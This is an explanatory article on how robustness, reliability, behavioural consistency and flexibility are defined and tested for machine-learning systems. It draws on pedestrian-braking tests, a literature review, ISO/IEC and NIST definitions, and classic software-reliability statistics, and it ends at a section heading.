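# Robustness, reliability, behavioural consistency and flexibility as requirements for machine learning systems

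## What quality requirements are, and how these four came to be grouped

Robustness, reliability, behavioural consistency and flexibility are four qualities that engineers require of software with a machine-learned component. Roughly speaking, a reliable system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses. A robust system keeps its performance when conditions depart from normal, a consistent one behaves similarly on repeated or equivalent requests, and a flexible one adjusts to regain lost performance. All four matter most after testing ends, when the inputs, the environment and the software itself begin to change.

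A functional requirement specifies what a system must do, such as brake for a pedestrian in a car's path. A non-functional requirement, or quality requirement, specifies how well the system must do it. For example, it might specify the speeds and lighting in which the car must be able to brake, and how many pedestrians per thousand it may fail to brake for.

Machine learning makes quality requirements harder to write and check because nobody writes the rules that the software follows. A conventional programmer specifies what the program should do with its inputs. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a collection of examples, so its behaviour depends on what those examples contain. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a requirements framework for such systems, treats some failure as inherent because a model has to generalise to cases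 outside its examples and can do so wrongly.

The model is also only part of what engineers have to test. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) define the learned component as the data processing that turns raw inputs into something the model can use, the trained model, and any later step that puts the model's output into the form other software needs. An ML-enabled system is a software system that relies on one or more such components. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies and merged duplicates, which left 80 groups. They judged that a developer could test 44 of the groups on the component alone, and that 10 made sense only for the whole system. They also asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test. Accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers,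 and most other qualities came up once or twice.

### A detector that passes its test and then fails

A system can be highly accurate in a test and still fail completely on a kind of input that the test left out. Pedestrian detection in cars is an example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates how well cars brake automatically for pedestrians. Its standard test uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version of that test.

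Two of the institute's researchers, Kidd and Spivey, then tested the effect of clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025). They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Under 20 lux of light, the level that US authorities recommend for crosswalks, the Honda slowed by 39% for the dummy in black and 62% for the dummy in white, but did not slow for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% for black clothing. Neither car slowed for the strips at any light level.

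The experiment was small, with up to three runs per condition, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly how these detectors work. Camera-based detection of people normally relies on a learned model, but IIHS tested the cars from the outside and does not say whether these systems use one. Kidd and Spivey could only guess that the strips had broken the human outline into pieces. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run but one, so such systems do not necessarily have this weakness. Kidd and Spivey also warned that organisations around the world test with dummies built to set specifications, which may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for the dummy.

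Crash records from real traffic show a similar gap. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reported that cars with automatic pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but found no difference on unlit roads at night. Newer systems do better in the dark. The motoring organisation AAA found that night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to the *AASHTO Journal*, but the effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

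What changed between the rating test and the later one was the mix of inputs. Engineers call this distribution shift: the data that a system meets in evaluation or use differ from the data that its developers worked with, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) puts it. A little arithmetic makes the effect clear. Call each occasion that requires the system to act a demand. Overall accuracy is then an average over kinds of demand,

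A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …,

where p is the share of demands of one kind and a is the accuracy on that kind. Take an invented detector that finds 99% of people in dark clothes and 5% of people in reflective strips. On a test set with nobody in strips it scores 99%. Near a stretch of roadworks, where one pedestrian in five wears them, it scores 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 80%. The detector is the same in both places. Enlarging the test set with more people in dark clothes would sharpen the estimate of 99% and reveal nothing about the 5%.

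### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for such events before learned detectors were used on the road. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguished three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what an investigator judges or supposes to be the cause.

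Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and it produces an error. The error causes further errors as the computation proceeds, and if one of them reaches the service that users receive, the system fails. A component's failure then acts as a fault in the system that contains it.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies the chain of fault, error and failure to learned models. Gaps in the training data or limits of the model's design leave the model with an insufficiency. When an input triggers it, the model produces a wrong output, which becomes a system failure unless a later step catches it. If the Honda's detector is a learned one, its training images may have contained too few people in reflective strips (the fault). When a dummy in strips appeared, the detector may have registered no pedestrian (the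 error), and the car did not brake (the failure).

Many errors never cause a failure. Avizienis and colleagues explained that redundancy in the system, deliberate or accidental, may stop the error. The system may also overwrite the faulty part of its state before using it, or never use it at all. But redundancy does not always prevent failure. Two of the three cars in the IIHS experiment had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not brake in the tests with the strips had both kinds of sensor.

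Errors can also spread for a while without any visible failure. In a self-driving system, a poor camera image can cause a mistake in object detection, which later causes a mistake in the car's estimate of its own position. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this sequence and warns that an analysis that ignores it can underestimate the risk to the whole system. The same masking that protects users can also hide faults from developers. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) notes that faults in AI systems may go undiscovered for some time because other parts compensate for them.

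In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues judged failure against what a system is for rather than its specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. For example, a braking system specified only for pedestrians in dark clothes could meet all its requirements and still let the car hit a road worker in high-visibility clothing.

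Standards disagree about terms such as "error" and "fault". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where an error can be a human mistake and a fault is its manifestation in the software, so the error comes before the fault.

### The review behind the grouping

Avizienis and colleagues listed reliability among the primary attributes of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. They classed robustness as a secondary attribute, concerned with faults from outside the system. They did not include flexibility or behavioural consistency among the primary attributes.

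*Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2025) is the source of this set of four. It is a systematic literature review of 130 studies, which means the researchers decided in advance how to search for studies and which ones to accept. The earlier preprint (De Martino and Palomba, 2023) covered only 69 studies, so its figures differ.

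In June 2024, De Martino and Palomba searched three databases for papers that combined machine-learning terms with the phrase "non-functional requirement". Only 11 of the 3,054 results were usable. Researchers tend to name the specific requirement they study, such as fairness, without mentioning the general category. So De Martino and Palomba also went through more than 56,000 papers published since 2012 in 13 conferences and nine journals, then followed citations backwards and forwards for four rounds. That left 169 candidates. They scored each from 0 to 1 on whether it defined the requirement clearly, whether it offered examples or data, and whether it discussed the field of application. They kept the 130 papers that scored above 1.6 in total, 91 of which came from the search through conferences and journals.

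De Martino and Palomba next extracted every quality that a study addressed and gave it a standard name. This took some interpretation. For example, they put a study that mentioned "memory problems" and "battery drain" under energy consumption. They then grouped qualities with similar purposes into six classes, using established class names where they could, partly from ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard on software quality. Accuracy is a class by itself. Efficiency covers speed, storage and scale, while Maintainability covers retraining, reuse and replacement. Sustainability includes fairness and ethics as well as energy and cost, and Usability is mostly about whether people can understand a model's outputs. The sixth class is "Resiliency", which they describe as the ability to adapt to and recover from adverse events while continuing to function. It contains eight qualities, which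 researchers have studied very unevenly.

| Requirement in the "Resiliency" class | Studies, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 65 |
| Security | 33 |
| "Behavioral" | 21 |
| Reliability | 15 |
| Safety | 14 |
| Privacy | 9 |
| Flexibility | 1 |
| Availability | 1 |

A study can count towards several rows. The review uses "Behavioral", without a noun, to mean how closely a model's outcomes match requirements and expectations, which is not quite the same as behaving alike on repeated demands.

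Half the studies deal with robustness and only one with flexibility, partly because of how the requirements were labelled. Retrainability (12 studies), transferability (10) and adaptability (1) all concern how a model handles new data or new surroundings, but they fall under Maintainability. Stability, which is how much a model's output changes when its input is disturbed, falls under Efficiency, although it seems closely related to robustness. The requirements could also be grouped differently. Lewis and colleagues, who drew on some of the same earlier literature, used seven categories, including one for security and privacy.

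De Martino and Palomba also marked each requirement as new with machine learning, unchanged by it, or altered in meaning. They marked all eight requirements in "Resiliency" as altered, which they did for no other class. Security, for instance, now has to cover theft of the model and attacks that manipulate its results, and privacy has to cover the reconstruction of someone's data from a model's outputs. The marks are their own judgement, which they support with short explanations, not measurements.

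Two people did all of this work. To check their selection of papers, they assessed 100 independently, agreed on 87%, discussed the rest, and then reached full agreement on another 50 before the first author continued alone. The first author also drafted the classes, and discussing them with the second led to changes in four cases. Independent judgements of this kind can differ considerably. When four members of Lewis's team separately labelled quality attributes as belonging to the component or to the system, their initial agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review's counts are also slightly inconsistent. De Martino and Palomba report 31 requirements, but their table of counts has 33 entries and their table of definitions has 29. The four extra entries in the table of counts are efficiency, maintainability,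 sustainability and usability, which the table of definitions uses only as names of classes.

The largest limitation is that they excluded papers with no explicit link to a non-functional requirement in the title, keywords, abstract, introduction or conclusions. This removed 99.8% of the papers from the conference, journal and citation searches. One was a paper on adversarial sampling, which generates difficult training examples, because it described the technique without naming a quality that it served. The conference list also favoured software engineering. Its three AI conferences did not include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where much of the technical work on robustness appears. The 65 studies on robustness are therefore only those that discussed it in terms of requirements, and the research literature on robustness is far larger.

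The review leaves out large language models and generative AI, and 77 of its studies concern computer vision. Papers on newer systems still cite it, including *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), but its counts don't cover chatbots or agents.

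## How robustness, reliability, consistency and flexibility are defined and told apart

De Martino and Palomba put robustness, reliability, consistency and flexibility in one class. These terms are common in engineering, but researchers and standards bodies define them differently. For example, two engineers might agree that a pedestrian detector must be reliable but test it in different ways. One might count missed pedestrians over a month of ordinary driving, and the other might take the car out in fog. Published definitions of reliability support both tests.

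In *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022) defined 35 qualities that practitioners had called important in interviews. They based these definitions on their own experience and on research papers, websites, blogs and forums. Lewis and colleagues defined only qualities that a developer can test on the learned component alone.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish a general standard on software quality, ISO/IEC 25010. The web guide *ISO 25010* lists its definitions. *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 25059, adds qualities specific to AI. A draft second edition, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), has the same definitions of those qualities where they concern robustness and adaptation, and voting on it closed in March 2026. The US National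 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own list in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising.

| Source | Reliability | Robustness | Consistency | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Martino and Palomba | Resilience to errors and to variations in the surroundings | Keeping performance under uncertain or adversarial conditions | "Behavioral": outcomes align with requirements and expectations | Adapting to changed inputs or surroundings without much loss of performance |
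| Habibullah and colleagues | Probability of working without failure for a number of uses or length of time | No entry | Different raters who use the same method get similar results | Reacting to changing demands or conditions |
| Lewis and colleagues | Working without failure in normal operation | Staying correct under specified faults or conditions | Equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs; equivalent models from similar training data | No entry; "domain adaptability" and "retrainability" are closest |
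| *ISO 25010* | Performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period | No entry | No entry | How far people can adapt a product to new requirements, uses or surroundings |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | As in 25010, with robustness added as a part of it | Staying correct "under any circumstances" | No entry | As in 25010 (draft edition only), plus a separate "functional adaptability" |
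| NIST | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Keeping performance in a variety of circumstances | No entry | No entry |

### Where the definitions collide

De Martino and Palomba define robustness, reliability and flexibility in similar terms, each describing a model that keeps performing well when something around it changes. A detector that finds pedestrians as well in fog as in sunshine would meet all three definitions, because it has kept its performance under uncertainty, withstood a variation in its surroundings and coped with changed inputs. De Martino and Palomba are a little clearer in the explanations that follow, where they describe reliability as consistent performance over time, which is closer to the usual engineering meaning, and flexibility as adjusting behaviour dynamically. But in the same passage they refer to "behavioral flexibility"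 as if it were one quality, although they list "behavioral" and "flexibility" separately.

Two of their other qualities, stability and adaptability, nearly repeat robustness and flexibility but belong to different classes. They define stability as the degree to which outputs vary under disturbance, which would make the most erratic model the most stable, so they presumably mean the reverse. Their explanation of stability, however, describes steady performance while developers keep updating the model. Adaptability differs from flexibility mainly in that its definition mentions changing requirements as well as changing environments. A team that used this taxonomy as a checklist could easily write the same requirement twice, or leave it out because it seemed to belong to another class.

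"Behavioral" causes a different problem because, as Habibullah and colleagues define it, it is closer to correctness than to a system's agreement with itself. For example, a detector that misses the same cyclist in the same photograph every time agrees with itself but violates its requirements.

Habibullah and colleagues' definition of consistency concerns people who rate a project, not the behaviour of software. They define repeatability separately as the variation in measurements that one person or instrument takes under the same conditions. Lewis and colleagues apply these ideas more directly to machine learning. Their repeatability concerns running a finished component on equivalent inputs, while their reproducibility concerns running the training procedure on similar data and getting models that function equivalently. A component could easily have one without the other. For example,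 a detector might always give the same output for a given image, while a second training run on slightly different photographs produces a detector that misses different people.

Habibullah and colleagues also grouped their qualities differently from the review. The three researchers discussed each definition and put qualities together if they had a similar purpose or if engineers could measure them in a similar way. This gave six clusters and a seventh group for leftovers:

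- correctness, including accuracy, reliability, consistency and fault tolerance
- understanding a system's decisions
- ethics, fairness and bias
- performance, such as speed
- adjustment to different environments, including flexibility, adaptability and portability
- privacy and security

Reliability and flexibility, which share the "Resiliency" class in the review, are therefore in separate clusters here. This arrangement is probably more useful for planning tests, because a tester measures reliability, like accuracy, by counting right and wrong results, whereas a test of flexibility also has to include some adjustment. However, Habibullah and colleagues intended the clusters only as a lightweight aid to research and did not check whether practitioners would sort the qualities the same way.

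The researchers had difficulty with the vagueness of the word "flexibility". They searched a database for papers that mentioned it together with machine learning, and each researcher judged which of 50 sampled papers treated flexibility as a quality of a machine-learning system. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54), and after discussion they accepted 23 of the 50. For adaptability, they accepted 34.

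### Reliability and robustness in the standards

The standards and official frameworks treat reliability more uniformly. NIST and *ISO 25010* both define it for stated conditions and a stated period. ERA's *Reliability*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, allows the period to be measured in units of use, such as cycles or kilometres, instead of hours. This suits software that responds to separate demands.

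Lewis and colleagues define reliability as working without failure in normal operation, but don't specify a period of time. Their definition resembles what *ISO 25010* calls faultlessness, which is only one part of reliability in that standard. The period matters because a component that succeeds on 95% of single demands may be very unlikely to get through a day's work without failing.

Another ISO/IEC definition describes reliability partly in terms of consistency. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, uses a definition from an information-security standard: "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Under this definition, a system would have to behave consistently and do what people intended. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, lists reliability, robustness and resilience separately in its vocabulary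 of trustworthiness. But ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary from which NIST took its definitions, has two entries for reliability and two for resilience, because its compilers kept more than one definition of some terms for different fields.

The distinction between reliability and robustness is less settled. NIST associates reliability with the conditions of expected use, and robustness with a broad range of circumstances, including unanticipated uses. ISO/IEC instead treats robustness as part of reliability, but also lists reliability among the environmental conditions under which a robust system should stay correct, so each term is defined partly by the other.

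ISO/IEC's phrase "under any circumstances" is also impossible to test, because no finite set of images covers every circumstance. A detector will find nobody if its lens has been painted over. Lewis and colleagues avoid this problem by referring to specified faults or conditions, which someone must then list. An older definition from 2010, quoted in *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference work, concerns invalid inputs and stressful surroundings. Invalid input is a familiar problem in conventional software, such as a date typed into a price field. But learned components can also fail on valid inputs, such as a photograph of a road worker in reflective strips.

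Unlike the others, NIST also requires a robust system to minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A car that recognises thick fog, slows down and asks the driver to take over behaves as NIST would want. But its detector may be finding far fewer pedestrians than usual, in which case the car has lost robustness as ISO/IEC defines it.

### Who does the adapting

Flexibility has changed meaning even within the same standard. According to ISO/IEC (2026), a draft on measuring software quality, it replaced portability in the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. It still has much in common with portability. *ISO 25010* divides flexibility into adaptability, scalability, installability and replaceability, which mostly concern what engineers can do to a product, such as moving it to other hardware or replacing it with a competing one.

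Functional adaptability, which ISO/IEC added for AI, is the degree to which a system can itself accurately acquire information from data or from the results of its earlier actions, and use that information in future predictions. ISO/IEC classifies it under functional suitability rather than flexibility. It includes continuous learning, but a system that only switches between classification models in response to events around it also qualifies.

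ISO/IEC warns that more functional adaptability is not always better. A system that learns from its own earlier choices can reinforce a poor one. Suppose a parcel inspection system opens only the parcels it flags as suspicious and learns from what inspectors find. If it wrongly classifies one kind of parcel as harmless, it will stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake, and further learning will entrench it. This is a good reason to define flexibility by how much performance a system regains, not by how much it changes.

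Habibullah and colleagues tried to define flexibility for different parts of an ML-enabled system. A flexible training algorithm copes with new demands without significant reimplementation. A flexible model reacts usefully to changing inputs and contexts without retraining. A flexible system does so without extensive retraining or reimplementation. They could not find a sensible meaning for the flexibility of training data or results. Their definition for models is hard to distinguish from robustness, since a detector that keeps working in fog also reacts usefully to changed inputs without retraining.

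Fog is hard to classify because it could fall under both flexibility and robustness. The software-architecture site arc42 quotes a note from ISO/IEC 25010:2023 that counts climate as part of a product's context of use. Fog would then be a change of context, which flexibility covers, as well as one of the circumstances in ISO/IEC's definition of robustness.

### Three questions about any test

The same condition can appear in tests of all four properties, so telling them apart depends on how the test is designed. It helps to ask what changes, what stays the same and what the tester compares.

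| Property | What changes? | What stays the same? | What does the tester compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Only the demands, as they arise in normal use | The component and its specified operating conditions | Results with requirements, over a stated number of demands or time |
| Robustness | The conditions | The component | Performance in changed conditions with performance in normal ones |
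| Behavioural consistency | The occasion, the wording or the version | What the demand calls for | Outputs with one another |
| Flexibility | The component, through adjustment | The new conditions and the budget for adjusting | Performance before and after the adjustment |

Each property can then be written as a formula. Let f be a component, c₀ the normal conditions and c₁ the changed ones. Let a(f, c) be the share of demands that f handles correctly under conditions c.

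**Reliability** over n demands is the probability of getting through all of them:

R(n) = P(no failure in n demands, under the specified conditions).

If every demand has the same chance a of success and the demands are independent, this is simply aⁿ.

**Robustness** is greater when the loss of performance is smaller:

L = a(f, c₀) − a(f, c₁).

When a requirement covers several changed conditions, the tester can report the loss for each of them, or the largest.

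**Behavioural consistency** is the probability that two outputs match:

K = P(f(x) matches g(x′)).

Here x and x′ are demands that call for the same output. To test repetition, the tester gives one component the same demand twice. To test rewording, they use x and a paraphrase of it, x′. To compare versions, they give the same demand to f and its new version, g. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match, because two chatbot answers can give the same advice in different words.

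**Flexibility** is the performance regained for a budget b of data, time or money:

G(b) = a(f_b, c₁) − a(f, c₁),

where f_b is the component after the adjustment.

Measuring reliability, robustness or flexibility requires some way of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. For an image detector, that usually means people marking where the pedestrians are. For a whole car, it may be enough to record whether it stopped in time. Consistency can be measured by comparing pairs of outputs without knowing the correct answers, so a developer can measure it on a million unlabelled images. Some consistency tests use inputs that are related but not equivalent. For example, if a pedestrian walks towards the camera in good light, a detector that has found her should keep detecting her. The tester needs to know how the two outputs should relate, but doesn't need a label for each image.

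A consistency score on its own is weak evidence of quality. A program that answers "no pedestrian" to every image scores 100%. If half the images contain a pedestrian, both with and without fog, the program is 50% accurate in each condition, so it also loses no accuracy in fog. A robustness requirement should therefore set a minimum level of performance as well as a maximum loss.

### Two detectors in fog

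In an invented example, detectors A and B each find 95% of pedestrians in clear weather. The developer tests both in fog, trains each on the same 500 foggy images, and then tests both again on new foggy images.

| | Clear weather | Fog, before training | Fog, after training | Loss in fog | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 60% | 94% | 35 points | 34 points |
| Detector B | 95% | 90% | 91% | 5 points | 1 point |

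B is more robust and A is more flexible. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather results would think them equally good. If the cars must drive in fog before anyone has collected the 500 images, B is much safer. If the developer can do the training first, A ends up 3 points ahead, provided it still works as well in clear weather.

B never had much to regain, which complicates the comparison of flexibility. If training had raised B from 90% to 95%, B would have recovered all of its loss, while A recovered 34 of 35 points, or about 97%. B would then be slightly more flexible by share recovered, although A would have gained far more points. Either measure is valid, but a requirement has to state which one it uses, along with the budget.

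Reliability also depends on the number of demands. Suppose the specified operating conditions cover only clear weather, where either detector finds a pedestrian with probability 0.95. If a detector encounters 20 pedestrians, each an independent demand, the probability that it finds all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Now suppose that the specification includes fog and that each pedestrian has a one in ten chance of appearing in it. Before training, A finds 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5% of pedestrians, and B finds 94.5%. The chance of finding 20 in a row is about 17% for A and 32% for B. The detectors are unchanged, but their difference in robustness has become a difference in reliability because the specification now covers fog. Whether a failure in fog counts against reliability depends on the specification, so ISO/IEC and NIST can classify the same failure differently without either being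 wrong about the detector.

The figure of 36% depends heavily on the assumption that detections are independent. If dirt covers a detector's lens one day in twenty, so that it finds nobody that day and everybody on the other days, it still finds 95% of pedestrians overall, provided every day brings the same number. But its chance of finding 20 in a row on a randomly chosen day is 95%. Successive frames of a video are also far from independent, because they show nearly the same scene.

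Consistency between versions needs different arithmetic. Suppose the developer releases a new version of a detector that answers yes or no to whether an image contains a pedestrian, and both versions are 95% accurate. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both make mistakes on the same 5% of images, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on entirely different images, they disagree on 10%. More generally, with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a share m of images on which both are wrong,

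disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2m.

A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot while its accuracy score stays the same. At the 10% end, the new version fails on one image in twenty that the old version got right, and other software or drivers may have come to depend on those correct results.

The same formula connects consistency with robustness. If 100 pedestrians were photographed twice from the same spot, once in clear air and once in fog, detector A would find 95 in the clear photographs and 60 in the foggy ones. Its answer would therefore change for between 35 and 45 of them. For detector B the range is 5 to 15. A large loss of performance always makes a detector inconsistent across the two conditions, but a detector can also be inconsistent without losing performance, for example by finding 90 people in each set of photographs but missing ten different people each time.

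### Cases that strain the separation

Some systems adjust without retraining. For example, a chatbot built on a large language model can pick up a new task from examples in the conversation while the model's weights stay the same. Suppose an assistant that reads invoices gets 70% of the fields right after a supplier changes its layout. The user corrects three invoices in the chat, and the assistant then gets 92% right on later ones.

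This looks like robustness if "unchanged component" means unchanged numbers in the model. It fits functional adaptability in ISO/IEC 25059, because the assistant used information from earlier results in later predictions. It also fits Habibullah and colleagues' description of model flexibility, since nobody retrained anything. Applying the three questions gives a more precise answer if the tester treats the conversation so far as part of the component. Comparing performance on the first invoice in the new layout with performance on the old layout measures robustness. The gain of 22 points, which took three corrections, measures flexibility. The assistant falls back to 70% when the user opens a new conversation without those corrections, so the requirement should also state how long a gain has to last.

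Within a conversation, the assistant is inconsistent if it changes a correct reading of an invoice field because the user wrote "are you sure?", since the question contained no new information about the invoice. Reading a field differently after a correction is not inconsistent, because the correction changed what the task required.

A system that switches between models is harder to classify. A car might have one detector for clear weather, another for fog, and a sensor that chooses between them. ISO/IEC would call this functional adaptability. The customer still has the car as delivered, so a test in fog would measure its robustness. But for the engineer responsible for the clear-weather detector, switching to the fog detector replaces the component. Both descriptions are legitimate, so the specification needs to state which part of the system it treats as fixed. If a technician had to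 install the fog detector by hand, the customer would be relying on flexibility and would want to know how long the work takes.

It is unclear what reliability means for a system that retrains itself every night, because the component keeps changing. Its consistency over time is also in doubt, since ISO/IEC notes that continuous learning can make a system produce different results for the same inputs. Mechanical engineering offers a partial precedent in ERA's notes on reliability, which allow the given conditions to include preventive maintenance. A reliability figure for a train can therefore assume that someone services the brakes on schedule. Similarly, a developer could treat the retraining procedure and its checks as fixed, and estimate reliability for the model and its updates together. That estimate would rest on a strong assumption, because servicing aims to return a brake to a known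 state, whereas retraining on new data can leave a model in a state that nobody has tested.

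## Reliability in conventional software and what changes with learned components

Engineers have estimated the reliability of software statistically since the early 1970s. They developed their methods for programs that change only when a programmer changes them, so the methods do not apply to a component that retrains itself every night. They suit many other learned components better, though rarely as well as they suit conventional programs.

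### Failure as a matter of chance

A program can have a probability of failure even though software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, noted that a program's faults are present from the beginning, so in one sense it is simply correct or incorrect. Its failures are still a matter of chance because the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, and some of them trigger a fault.

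With p as the probability that a demand ends in failure, the earlier formula for getting through n independent demands becomes

R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a program that receives K demands an hour and runs for t hours, this is very nearly

R(t) = e^(−Kpt).

The product Kp is the failure intensity, which is the expected number of failures per hour. At an intensity of 0.01 failures per hour, a program has about a 90% chance of running for ten hours without failure and a 37% chance of running for 100 hours.

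The value of p depends on what people ask the program to do. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, including the kinds of demand and how often each occurs. The same program can therefore have different values of p in different places, as the invented detector did on its test set and near the roadworks.

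Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, built a test procedure on this idea. The engineers agree on what counts as a failure, an operational profile and a target failure intensity. The testers draw test cases at random, in the profile's proportions, and record the processor time between failures. They stop when they can conclude, at the chosen level of confidence, that the program has met the target. Testers who pick difficult cases by hand may find more faults, but the failure rate they measure is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

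### Reliability growth models

Programmers normally repair the faults that testing uncovers, so the failure intensity should fall as testing goes on. A reliability growth model estimates how far it has fallen. One of the simplest is the Goel–Okumoto model of 1979. *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) lists its assumptions: all failures come from defects in the program, programmers remove each defect as soon as it causes a failure without adding another, and testing uncovers defects at a rate proportional to the number left.

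Let m(t) be the expected number of defects found by time t, a the number that unlimited testing would find, and b the rate at which testing finds each one. Then

dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The failure intensity is the slope of this curve, λ(t) = ab·e^(−bt). A hypothetical program with a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour initially fails twice an hour. After 100 hours, testers have found about 86 defects and the intensity has fallen to 0.27 failures per hour. After 300 hours it is about 0.005, and the program has a 95% chance of running for ten hours without failure.

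Musa and Ackerman fitted a curve of the same form to 98 failures from 11 hours of processor time. They estimated that there would eventually be about 105 failures and that the failure intensity had dropped from 13 an hour to 0.85. The latter figure was considerably uncertain, with a 95% upper limit of 1.47. They also described a model in which early repairs help more than later ones, which suits programs with a few very common demands and many rare ones.

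Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2004), in *Analysis of Software Fault Removal Policies*, called it impractical to assume that faults are repaired instantly and perfectly. They cited studies in which most of the faults that customers encountered were ones that programmers had introduced while removing other faults.

### What a test without failures can show

Sometimes the program is finished and the testers see no failures at all. They still can't conclude that p is zero, but they can rule out large values of p, because a program with a large p would probably have failed during the test. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n independent demands would have had only a 5% chance:

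(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the exact version for small medical trials, where doctors may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because none of the few patients had a bad reaction.

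Testers therefore need about 30,000 demands without a failure to show that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. For 99% confidence they need about 46,000. Even a program ten times better than required, which fails once in 100,000 demands, has roughly a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000. If the testers see one failure and do not change the program, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need some 47,000 demands in total. If they repair the program, it is a new program, and a cautious assessor will start counting again from zero.

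### Very low failure rates

Aircraft controls and similar systems require far smaller probabilities of failure. Butler and Finelli considered a probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

Reliability growth models don't help much. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment on six programs, in which each repair had reduced the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, and assumed this trend would continue indefinitely. For one program, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

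These figures assume ten inputs a second, as in a flight controller. Butler and Finelli also calculated a test time of 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input. The limit therefore depends on how much faster than real time a test can run. A pedestrian detector has the same problem as the flight controller because video also supplies many inputs a second.

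Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Other kinds of evidence add limited confidence. If a development method has produced a good enough product in ten projects out of ten, a similar calculation puts its chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12. A mathematical proof can add confidence, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini judged that all this evidence combined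 would still fall well short of the most demanding requirements.

Readers often thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit, about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, on the reliability that can be demonstrated. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied this and explained that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible by then, but the results were only as trustworthy as the simulator and the method of checking answers. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion demands without a failure. Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive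 analyses behind claims of this kind are often wrong.

### The assumptions, one by one

All of these limits apply to learned components too. The remaining difference is that learned components usually fit the assumptions behind the calculations less well than conventional programs, which don't fit them perfectly either.

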